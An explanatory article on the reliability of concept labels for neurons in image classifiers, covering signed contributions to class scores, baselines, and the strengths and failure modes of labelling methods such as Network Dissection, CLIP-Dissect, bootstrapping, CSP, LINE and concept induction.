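# Neuron-level concept labels in vision models: their reliability and the meaning of positive and negative contributions

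## What a labelled list of contributing neurons claims

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and gives a score to every class it has learned, such as goldfinch, toaster or ski resort. It computes these scores through many hidden units, which have no names. Some explanation tools list the hidden units that did most to raise or lower the winning score and label each with a word or short phrase. A list might show, for example, that "yellow" counted for a goldfinch and "blue feathers" counted against it. Engineers use such lists to work out why a classifier made a mistake, and sometimes to repair it by hand. The lists are easy to read, but each line depends on a calculation and a choice of label, and either can be wrong without any sign of it in the list.

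### From pixels to a class score

Much of the work on these lists concerns convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters over the picture, then more filters over the results, layer after layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid. The network averages each grid to one number, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores.

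Researchers in this area usually call a whole channel a "neuron", as *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does explicitly. A neuron in this sense is a unit of the network that produces one number for each image, called its activation. A concept label is a word or phrase that a person, or more often a program, assigns to the neuron to describe what it responds to. Researchers find or test labels by running a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network.

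The final layer itself is simple. For every class it holds one weight per neuron and one constant, the bias, and it computes

logit = bias + sum over all neurons of (weight × activation)

The logit is the class's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total of the results. For one image, a neuron's contribution to a class is its signed term in the sum, which is its weight times its activation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote the class score as this weighted sum of pooled channels. They set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. The formula has hardly changed since. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, split each class score into a bias and "signed concept contributions".

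The bias and all the contributions add up exactly to the logit. This is why most methods compute contributions only from the layer just before the final one, as *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) observes. When a neuron is in an earlier layer, later layers transform its effect nonlinearly, so researchers need other measures, such as the integrated gradients in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

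### A goldfinch, worked through

Imagine a network with only three neurons before its final layer, looking at a picture of a bird. The network and all its numbers are invented. For the class "goldfinch" the bias is 0.2, and the rest looks like this:

| Label | Activation | Weight for "goldfinch" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| bird feeder | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| blue feathers | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

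The logit is 0.2 + 2.4 + 0.5 − 1.4 = 1.7. The obvious reading is that yellow raised the goldfinch logit, a feeder raised it slightly, and blue feathers lowered it.

That reading is fair for the logit but not necessarily for the probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the "blue feathers" neuron has a weight of −1.0 for every other class, it lowers the goldfinch logit by 1.4 and every other logit by 2.0. Goldfinch then becomes more probable, even though its list shows "blue feathers" as a negative contribution.

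Kuroki and Yamasaki report a real case that resembles the invented one. ResNet-50 had mistaken a picture of an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, for a goldfinch. In their list for "indigo bunting", "yellow" had a large negative contribution. When they masked the yellow regions of the picture, "indigo bunting" scored higher than "goldfinch", and the network classified the bird correctly. They calculated contributions by masking channels and measuring the change in score, rather than by multiplying weight by activation. The minus sign still meant what a reader would assume, that yellow counted against "indigo bunting", and the result of masking the picture supported that reading.

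### Where a minus sign comes from

ResNet-50 ends each block of layers with a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The 49 numbers in each final grid are therefore zero or more, and so is their average, which is the neuron's activation. Because a contribution is weight times activation, it can be negative only when the neuron is active and the class has a negative weight on it. A neuron with zero activation contributes zero whatever its weight, so a concept missing from the picture does not appear in the list as a positive or negative contribution, assuming its neuron is then inactive.

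Many models also centre the activations, subtracting from each neuron's activation its average over the training images, and often they divide by the standard deviation too. This is common in concept bottleneck models, classifiers whose last hidden layer learns one unit for each named concept. Yan and colleagues do it, as do Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. After centring, a neuron that is less active than its average has a negative activation, so two further combinations of signs are possible.

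Take the same goldfinch picture and invent three averages: 1.0 for "yellow", 1.5 for "bird feeder" and 0.5 for "blue feathers".

| Label | Centred activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | +2.0 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| bird feeder | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| blue feathers | +1.5 | −0.7 | −1.05 |

The bias rises from 0.2 to 1.4 to offset the subtraction, so the logit is still 1.4 + 1.6 − 0.25 − 1.05 = 1.7. The network, the picture and the score are unchanged, but the contribution of "bird feeder" has gone from positive to negative. The minus sign now means that a neuron that favours goldfinches responded more weakly than usual, not that a feeder counts against them.

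The other new combination occurs in a picture with no blue in it. "Blue feathers" then has an activation of 0, a centred activation of −0.5, and a contribution of −0.5 × −0.7 = +0.35, so the lack of blue raises the score. Oikarinen and colleagues print "NOT" in front of the concept in such cases. A negative contribution can therefore come from a present concept that counts against the class or from a missing one that would have supported it, and a positive contribution can come from a present concept that supports the class or from a missing one that would have counted against it. A list with only labels and signed numbers does not show whether the concept was present or missing.

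Some lists contain almost no negative contributions, which may also reflect how the model was built more than what is in the image. *VLG-CBM* (2024) compares three bottleneck models and finds negative contributions only in the one with a dense final layer, where every concept has a weight for every class. The paper hypothesizes that training for a sparse final layer leaves weights mostly on concepts that belong to the class.

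Ablation makes the choice of baseline explicit. Ablating a neuron means setting its activation to zero, or to its average over a set of images, and seeing what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists both among the most common versions. In a final layer, these two versions match the two tables above. Setting "bird feeder" to zero lowers the goldfinch logit from 1.7 to 1.2, so the neuron's contribution is positive relative to zero. It is negative relative to the neuron's average of 1.5, because setting the activation to that value raises the logit to 1.95.

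Neither zero nor the average is the true baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, which seems to favour the average. However, in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. A list of contributions should therefore state which baseline it uses.

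### Four claims

Anyone who relies on a labelled list accepts four claims, usually without noticing that there are four:

1. Each label is right, in that it names what the neuron responds to.
2. Each contribution is measured correctly, so that the number is what the neuron really added to the score or took from it.
3. The reader takes each sign correctly, and does not mistake a missing concept for a present one.
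4. The listed neurons account for enough of the score to explain it.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. If we swapped the labels "yellow" and "bird feeder" in the goldfinch example, every number would still be exact, but the explanation would no longer make sense.

The labels are the weakest part of such a list because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, but not to a quality that cats and cars might share, such as sleekness. If a program labels that neuron "cat", the label will be right for some pictures and badly wrong for a picture of a car. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting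 the concepts overlap.

One response is to replace the neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a larger set of features, few of them active at once, and learns to rebuild the original activations from those few. The aim is for each feature to stand for one concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) finds that SAEs reduce the overlap between concepts, but that polysemantic units remain.

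Most labels now come from programs, many of which depend on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. CLIP is trained to place each image close to its own caption and far from other captions. A program can then score how well any word fits any image by measuring their similarity in that space. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect uses such scores to choose a neuron's label from a word list. Labels produced this way inherit CLIP's weaknesses. Kuroki and Yamasaki note that CLIP tends to focus on the most prominent thing in an image and has difficulty with finer detail.

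Concept bottleneck models avoid the problem only partly, although each unit is trained to match a concept named in advance. Yan and colleagues show an earlier bottleneck model that correctly predicts that a picture contains a cat's leg, but the evidence for "leg" is strongest on the background, not the leg.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, distinguish two things a neuron's label can describe. An input-based label describes which images activate the neuron, and an output-based label describes how that activation affects the network's output. In their view, an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly in different words. Lists of contributions typically pair an input-based label with an output-side number, so the label may not describe the effect that the number measures.

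Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, produced labels of both kinds for SAE features in the image-reading parts of two vision-language models. For the input-based label, a language model described the five images that activated a feature most. For the other label, they fed in a blank white image, added the feature to the network's internal state (steering), and asked the language model what it saw. One feature was labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images. The label from steering described a dense tangle of thin branches with dark berries and didn't mention a bird.

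The same mistake recurred among the 300 features of one model where the two methods' scores differed most. The image-based label named an animal instead of the background 125 times when the images carried a heat map of the activation, and 23 times when a mask hid everything outside the activated region. These are not error rates for labels in general, because the features were chosen for disagreement between the methods. However, steering labels did not do better in every comparison. In the same model, pictures generated from a steering label activated the feature more than a random picture did about 68% of the time, compared with 72 to 79% for image-based labels. The best labels came from using both sources, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports the same for language models.

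Coverage is easier to check. ResNet-50 has 2,048 contributions to every logit, and a printed list might have five. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) keeps those with the largest absolute values, which at least treats positive and negative contributions alike. A list of only positive entries would show 2.9 for the invented goldfinch and omit the 1.4 that "blue feathers" subtracted.

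A better list also includes the sum of the contributions it leaves out. One example in *VLG-CBM* has five entries that add up to 2.85 and a last line, "Sum of other concepts", with 0.37, so the visible entries make up 89% of the total. But the last line is a net figure, so it can hide large contributions of opposite sign. For example, hidden contributions of +5.00 and −4.63 would also add up to 0.37.

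How much a short list of neurons can explain depends on the question. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes ablations in one convolutional layer of a scene classifier with 512 units. Setting four of them to zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scene classes barely changed. Removing the 492 least important units for a class, leaving only 20, lowered accuracy on that class by only 3.6% on average. So about 20 neurons can account for most of a yes-or-no decision about one class, but for much less of the choice among several hundred classes, because scoring the other classes depends on the other units.

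Four of the seven cases that follow test the labels. They involve a ResNet-50 labelled twice using different images, 64 neurons of a scene classifier tested on new images, labels scored on all images instead of only the few that activate a neuron most strongly, and several neurons that share the label "fish". Two more cases test how signs are interpreted, using negative and "NOT" entries in a bird classifier and neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. The remaining case concerns measurement in earlier layers, where weight times activation no longer gives a neuron's contribution. No case focuses on coverage, because anyone who has all the contributions in a final layer can calculate it by adding them.

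## Labelling a ResNet-50 from its strongest activations, then again on resampled images

Most labelling programs look for a word that fits the images on which a neuron is most active. The label therefore depends on which images the researcher shows the network and which words the program can choose from. Most current programs build on Network Dissection (2017) and CLIP-Dissect (2022), which are limited by their images and words in different ways.

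### Network Dissection

David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection in 2017. Oikarinen and Weng describe it as the first method to label individual neurons automatically. It needs pictures in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, what each region shows. Bau's team built such a collection, called Broden, with about 63,000 images and 1,198 concepts. For each neuron, the method works like this:

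1. Run every Broden image through the network and keep the neuron's whole grid of values, not only the average.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the value is among the neuron's highest 0.5% over the whole collection.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that people labelled with that concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either.
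4. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. If the marked pixels and the concept's pixels cover equal areas, an overlap of just under 8% of each area is enough to pass. The cutoff is this low because the marked pixels make up only about 0.5% of the collection. A concept that covers 5% of all pixels can score at most 0.1, even when every marked pixel lies inside it, and one that covers more than 12.5% can never pass.

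A major advantage of the method is that it takes into account where in the image a neuron responds. If a neuron responds to the grass under a cow, its marked pixels will lie on the grass, and "cow" will score badly. However, the method is limited to a fixed list of concepts, because people must outline each new concept in many pictures. A neuron that responds to something outside the list gets a poorly fitting label or none. The 2020 version, used in the ski-resort ablations, replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, but it can still name only what that model has learned to outline. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) add in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that the one or two words a fixed list offers are often too few to describe what a middle-layer neuron detects.

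### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect does not use the outlines. It takes any set of images and any list of words, and uses CLIP to score how similar each image is to each word. This gives a table with a row for every image and a column for every word. CLIP-Dissect then records the neuron's average activation on each image and finds the word whose column best matches those activations.

Almost everything depends on what "best matches" means. Oikarinen and Weng tried the obvious measure, the cosine similarity between the two columns of numbers, and it did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images with the highest activations. In its standard form, a word's score is

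sum over the 100 images of log(1 + m × (p − 1)), minus a correction for words that fit many neurons

Here p is the probability CLIP gives the word for that image, and the probabilities of all the words in the list add up to 1. The weight m falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth. If a word does not fit an image at all, p is 0, and the word's score drops by about 6.2 for the strongest image but only 3.5 for the hundredth. The correction subtracts the score the word would get for a typical neuron in the same layer, which keeps a vague word from becoming the label for every neuron.

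The standard set-up combines Broden with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the dataset of labelled photographs that ResNet-50 is usually trained on. Fewer than one in a thousand of these roughly 113,000 images affect any particular neuron's label.

Oikarinen and Weng tested labelling on the final layer, where each unit stands for a named class, because nobody knows the right labels for hidden neurons. They drew candidate labels first from the 1,000 class names and then from 20,000 common English words. For the longer list, they measured how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name, on a scale where 1 means identical.

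| Probing images | Exact class name found (list of class names) | Closeness to class name (20,000 common words) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 0.37 |
| Broden | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| ImageNet validation | 95.0% | 0.53 |

The method is right 95% of the time when the list of candidate words includes the true answer and the images resemble the network's training images. It loses up to half of its correct answers when the images differ. If the list contains common words instead, the labels are only loosely related to the truth, partly because many ImageNet classes have names that no such list would include. The problem is worse for hidden neurons, because nobody knows which word to add.

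The images in the CIFAR-100 row are small pictures in 100 classes, none of them dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could never do this, because a concept that appears in no image has an IoU of zero. I don't find the result very reassuring, though, because CLIP-Dissect inferred these labels from things that merely resemble the concept, and it got most of them wrong.

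Labels for early-layer neurons can be wrong even when they are based on many images. In ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect labelled one first-layer neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. A third neuron responds to white backgrounds, which its label missed. CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image the activation occurs, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to stripes from one that responds to the whole zebra.

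Crowdworkers who compared the labels with each neuron's ten strongest images rated them 3.57 out of 5 on average, but they also gave 2.61 to words picked at random. Oikarinen and Weng ran another test that is closer to how a reader uses a list of contributions. For each image, they took the neuron with the largest positive contribution to the predicted class and guessed the class from that neuron's label alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with labels from CLIP-Dissect and 3.4% with labels from Network Dissection. A neuron can usefully support a class without sharing its name, so nobody should expect a figure near 100%. Still, the label of the top entry in a list is usually a poor guide to which class the entry supports.

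### How many images a label needs

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats labelling as machine learning in reverse, because the goal is to find a human concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. In both cases the match can look better on a sample than it really is, and learning theory has long had tools for bounding the difference.

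Take the simplest score, accuracy, which is the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, each being either on or off. For one word and n random images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured score is likely to be from the true one. With W words there are W chances for a lucky score, so the bound has to be wider. With probability at least 1 − δ, every word's measured accuracy is within

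√( ln(2W/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. For 50,000 images, 20,000 words and δ = 5%, this comes to 0.012. The winning word may be overrated by that much and the truly best word underrated by as much, so the winner is at most 0.023 worse than the best word in the list. A long word list costs little here. Cutting it from 20,000 words to Broden's 1,198 reduces the error only from 0.012 to 0.010.

Rare concepts need many more images to reach the same error bound. Recall, the share of a concept's images on which the neuron is active, is calculated only from images that contain the concept, so n in the formula becomes the number of those images. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a set of 50,000 has about 50 examples, and the error bound rises to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting back to 0.012 would take 50 million images. Rarity also increases the error in AUROC, the probability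 that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. In simulations with a concept of this rarity, Yan and colleagues found that recall and AUROC had much larger errors than precision or IoU, and that accuracy had the smallest.

However, accuracy can stabilize quickly and still fail to distinguish a good label from one that describes no images. In the simulation, the neuron was active on 5% of images, and the rare concept matched its activity on 95.08% of them all. A label that described no images would have scored 95%.

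The bound also assumes that the images are a random sample of the kind the user cares about, and that the judgements of which images show the concept are correct. If CLIP labels foxes as dogs, adding more images will make the score more precise but won't correct that error.

Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on the last block of ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet images to see how the number of images affects the labels of real neurons. Across the four runs, neuron 2 received three different labels ("merchandising", "slogan" and "signage"), as did neuron 20 ("python", "sculpture" and "reptiles"). Yan and colleagues judged from such examples that the labels improved with more images, which is plausible but rests on a few neurons. If the 100-image run kept the standard setting of 100 top images, every image in the set counted as a top image, and the activations could hardly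 influence the label.

### A hundred resamples

A researcher usually has one probing dataset and cannot draw fresh ones to see whether the labels survive. The bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, imitates fresh draws by resampling the data at hand. Yan and colleagues apply it to any labelling method in three steps:

1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Do this 100 times.
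2. Label the neuron separately on each of the 100 sets.
3. Count how often each label occurs. Starting with the most frequent, keep adding labels until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Suppose a neuron gets the label "bird" in 70 of 100 runs, "feathers" in 20, "beak" in 6 and "nest" in 4. The procedure would keep the first three labels, which cover 96 runs, and report them as a set instead of choosing one.

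Because images are drawn with replacement, a resample contains about 63% of the original images, some of them several times. This affects CLIP-Dissect, which relies on the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly. The strongest image is missing from more than a third of the resamples.

On ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable and more concrete. CLIP-Dissect's were more varied and often abstract, including "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are hard to picture as things a neuron could detect. The variety sometimes helped, as with neuron 89, where CLIP-Dissect produced "Birding", a label Network Dissection missed. Yan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on two other networks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. ConvNeXt-Base is a newer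 convolutional network. The table gives the average share of runs in which a neuron received its most common label, and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Network Dissection: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
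| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

A rerun is less likely to reproduce every label in a printed list of contributions than the label of a single neuron. If five neurons each received their usual label at the average ResNet-50 rate, independently of one another, a rerun would reproduce all five labels about 13% of the time with CLIP-Dissect and about 31% with Network Dissection.

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses position. That may be partly right, but it does not explain the result on ConvNeXt-Base, where Network Dissection also uses position and its most common label is chosen in barely a quarter of the runs. The word lists probably matter too. Network Dissection cannot produce "fostering" because Broden has no entry for it. A long list of English words also contains many near-synonyms, and "bird", "birds" and "birding" count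 as three different labels. Some of CLIP-Dissect's instability may therefore reflect changes in wording rather than meaning.

The test is fast enough to run routinely, because the network and CLIP process each image only once. On ConvNeXt-Base with Broden's concepts, the 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time. With 20,000 words, the resamples took about 349 seconds, while computing the activations took about 278.

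### What the guarantee requires

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the bootstrap's set of labels contains the right concept. The result requires that the right concept is in the word list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin Δ. If Δ is large compared with the sampling error, a single run rarely picks the wrong word. Let p be the upper bound on the chance that it does. For 100 runs and a set covering exactly 95 of them, the probability that the set contains the right concept is at least the probability of four or fewer errors in 100 independent tries, each with error probability p. This minimum is 99.7% when p is 1%, but only 44% when p is 5%.

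The stated formula gives a weaker guarantee than the argument behind it supports. The right concept can be missing from the set only if it won at most five runs, so at least 95 runs must have gone wrong, which is extremely unlikely when p is 5%. The appendix proof ends with a different formula, which swaps p and 1 − p and gives a guarantee close to zero when p is small. Anyone who wants to quote a coverage figure from either version should first rework the argument.

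The bound on p applies to a probing dataset newly drawn from the world, but all 100 resamples come from the same dataset. If that dataset has few snakes, or snakes only on sand, so will the resamples, and the runs can all go wrong for the same reason. Treating them as 100 independent tries makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The required margin is also large. With accuracy as the score, 50,000 images and 20,000 words, the right word must beat every other by about 0.025 to get p down to 1%. "Bird" is unlikely to beat "birds" by that much. With recall as the score and a concept found in one image per 1,000, the required margin is about 0.78, which hardly any concept could achieve. For a polysemantic neuron, the condition may not make sense, since there is no single right concept to put in the list.

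An unstable label is good reason for doubt, but a stable label can also be wrong. If most of the striped things in the images are zebras, a neuron that detects stripes can be labelled "zebra" in all 100 runs. Resampling shows how much a label depends on which images happen to be drawn, but it cannot correct a bias that every sample shares.

### Leaving neurons unlabelled

The simplest remedy is to print no label when none fits well. Oikarinen and Weng proposed a cutoff of 0.16 on the SoftWPMI score, chosen so that labels above it would average at least 0.75 in their own ratings, where 1 means that a label fits the ten images that activate the neuron most strongly. Labels below the cutoff averaged 0.53. About 78% of the ResNet-50 neurons they examined had labels that scored above it.

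A fixed cutoff doesn't transfer well to other images or word lists, because the scores depend on both. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) instead used each layer's average score as its cutoff. In four vision transformers with 12 layers of 768 neurons, this left an average of between 309 and 331 labelled neurons per layer, a little over 40%. In the last block of ResNet-50, 893 of 2,048 neurons kept their labels. Only 1,450 of the 20,000 words in the list appeared as labels across all the models. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons were labelled "green".

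Because the cutoff is an average, some labels would pass even in a layer where every label was bad. It also hides real differences between layers, as Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge. Their confidence that the models have learned the concepts that pass nevertheless seems too strong. The score measures how well a word fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so "zebra" can score highly on pictures of zebras without showing that the model has learned the concept. The cutoff also makes a list of contributions harder to interpret, because unlabelled neurons still add to or subtract from the class score. In ResNet-50, more than half of the entries would have no label.

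### Comparing active images with inactive ones

The zebra problem arises because the strongest images share more than one thing. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) addresses it by adding images that look similar but barely activate the neuron. Its opening example is a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so the strongest images are full of cats, and a method given only those images may label the neuron "cat". Similar pictures of cats without cartons barely activate the neuron, which shows that it isn't responding to the cat. A vision-language model given both groups can suggest "cat in carton" or, better, "carton".

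Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) builds the comparison into the choice of label. For each of the 30 strongest images it finds the most similar image, by CLIP's measure, that activates the neuron less than average. CLIP represents each image as a vector of length 1. CSP then computes

v = a − γ (a · b) b

where a is the vector of the active image, b that of its inactive partner, and γ a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, the formula removes everything in a that points in the direction of b. CSP adds up the 30 results, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the word whose own CLIP vector fits the total best.

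The method corrected some labels. A sparse autoencoder feature that other methods labelled "spider" or "garden_spider" became "spider_web", and one of the images that activated it most strongly showed a web with no spider. In ResNet-50, the label for neuron 1560 changed from "resort_area" under an older method to "thatch_palm".

Bouanani and colleagues tested this on the 200 ResNet-50 neurons with the highest average activation, using an image generator to draw pictures of each label. When both methods chose from the same list of words, pictures of CSP's labels activated the neurons to 34.4% of their maximum on average, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect's. Adding words that a vision-language model had proposed after seeing both groups of images raised the figures to 41.2% for CSP and 38.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Adding these words therefore increased activation more than switching from CLIP-Dissect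 to CSP did. Linear Explanations, a rival method, did better than CSP on a different measure, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well the label fits each real image.

Subtraction can also remove too much. One feature responded to elephants, and the paired images that did not activate it showed other animals in similar landscapes. CSP subtracted what the images had in common, including much of what makes an elephant an animal, and produced the label "elephant_tree", which is a plant. Halving γ restored "african_elephant". The carton example carries the same risk, because if that neuron responds only to a cat in a carton, subtracting the cat would leave the neat but wrong label "carton".

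In a test on 64 features of a skin-lesion model, the active and inactive images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction removes 92% of the vector's squared length, and what is left may be mostly noise. Full CSP had a correlation score of 12.2% with only the eight diagnostic classes as labels, well below CLIP-Dissect's 21.5%. CSP scored highest, at 25.3%, with γ at 0.5 and a richer set of candidate labels, but there is no settled way to choose γ in advance.

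### Searching for a better word

A method that chooses a label from a list can't find the right word if the list doesn't contain it. Bai and colleagues had already replaced the list with captions. Their program describes the images that most strongly activate a neuron, has a language model summarize the descriptions into five candidate labels, and then tests the candidates on generated pictures. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a repeated search. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. In each round, a language model uses the names and their scores to propose a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and one attempt at a summary, LINE selects the concept with the highest score.

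The language model proposed the winning label for 25% of neurons on average, which gives some idea of how often a list of class names is inadequate. On ResNet-50, a generated picture of LINE's label activated the neuron more than a random photograph did 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect. That test favours LINE, which selects its labels by activation on generated pictures. On real photographs LINE still did better than CLIP-Dissect, but the correlations between activation and label were tiny, at 0.081 against 0.033. Across all the networks tested, the full search scored 0.047 on this measure, barely more than the 0.045 from taking the best of the starting class names.

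For neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the search found a better label than those it started with, but its later steps didn't improve on it. The best starting label was "pool table", with a score of 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" and "barbell". In the third round the language model produced "weightlifting", which had the highest score, 1.46. The remaining rounds stayed with gym equipment, and twice the model repeated a word already on the list. The final summary, "table-based exercise", combined the table and exercise themes and scored only 0.66.

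Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that, for polysemantic neurons, the search may follow one strong direction and neglect the others. Pool tables still activated neuron 1255 60% as strongly as weightlifting did. If the network classified a picture of a games room and this neuron appeared among the contributions, the list would give "weightlifting" as a reason for the prediction, although the picture contains no weights. Keeping the scores of all the candidate labels would at least let the reader see that "pool table" had been a serious candidate.

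## Testing the labels of 64 neurons in a scene classifier on new images

A neuron's label may fit the images used to find it but fail on others. Since 2023, a research group at Kansas State University has tested for this. The group labels the neurons of a small layer, searches the web for images that match each label, and counts how many of those images and how many images of other things activate the neuron.

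In the first study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues trained ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedroom, highway and skyscraper. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have marked the objects in each picture. The network's last hidden layer has only 64 neurons. Each is a single unit rather than a channel, and computes one number from the previous layer's outputs.

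### From marked objects to a label

The labelling method, concept induction, comes from research on the Semantic Web, which writes knowledge as logical statements that a program can reason with. For each neuron it works like this:

1. Run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and note the neuron's highest activation.
2. Put images that reach at least 80% of that value in a positive group and images at or below 20% in a negative group. Ignore the rest.
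3. Link every image to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, by matching the names of its marked objects to the names of classes.
4. Search for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive images and not the negative ones.

ECII, the program that does the search, scores each candidate by its coverage:

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that do not fit) / all images in both groups

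Neuron 1's highest activation was 10.90, so images that activated it at 8.72 or more counted as positive, and images at 2.18 or less counted as negative. The best class was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

Unlike CLIP-Dissect, this method does not depend on a second neural network, and anyone can check which images a label fits. However, its only evidence is the objects that people have marked. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may instead respond to colours, contrasts or the position of lines, which the method cannot detect.

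High coverage is also weak evidence that a label is correct. Every active neuron's top label scored above 0.96. Neuron 60's, "paper towels and jar", scored 0.999, yet none of the new pictures found with that label activated the neuron. These scores are probably high because few images activate a neuron strongly and many barely activate it. Coverage is accuracy across the two groups, so here too a label that described no images could score close to 1.

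### Searching for new pictures

Dalal and colleagues tested each label as a hypothesis by searching for it on Google Images. They downloaded roughly 100 to 200 pictures for most labels and ran 80% of them through the network. Of 186 pictures found with "crosswalk", 165 activated neuron 1, a target activation of 88.7%. Its non-target activation, the share of pictures found with other neurons' labels that also activated it, was 28.9%. They counted a label as confirmed if target activation was at least 80%, regardless of non-target activation.

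Twenty labels passed and then underwent a Mann-Whitney U test on the remaining images. This test ranks all the activations and checks whether those for target images tend to rank higher than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed it too. The exception was "building", whose neuron was active on 81% of the remaining target images and 73% of the remaining non-target images.

The 2023 paper says that a picture "activates" a neuron when it reaches 80% of the neuron's highest activation, but its results are inconsistent with that definition. If 43 of the 47 reserved crosswalk pictures had reached the 80% threshold of 8.72, the average activation across all 47 would be at least 8.0, but the paper reports 4.17. The percentages must therefore count any activation above zero. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) dropped the 80% wording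 for activations and kept the figures.

This makes the test much easier to pass than it sounds. It also shows a gap between the method's two stages, since the median crosswalk picture gave an activation of 4.13, in the middle range that the labelling stage ignores.

### The repetition on SUN2012

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and a different scene dataset, SUN2012. The layer again had 64 neurons and the classifier ten classes, with "snowy mountain" replacing "conference room". This time 32 labels reached 80% target activation, and 29 of those passed the significance test. The three that failed were "cars", "plant" and "field", although "cars" and "field" each passed as the label of another neuron.

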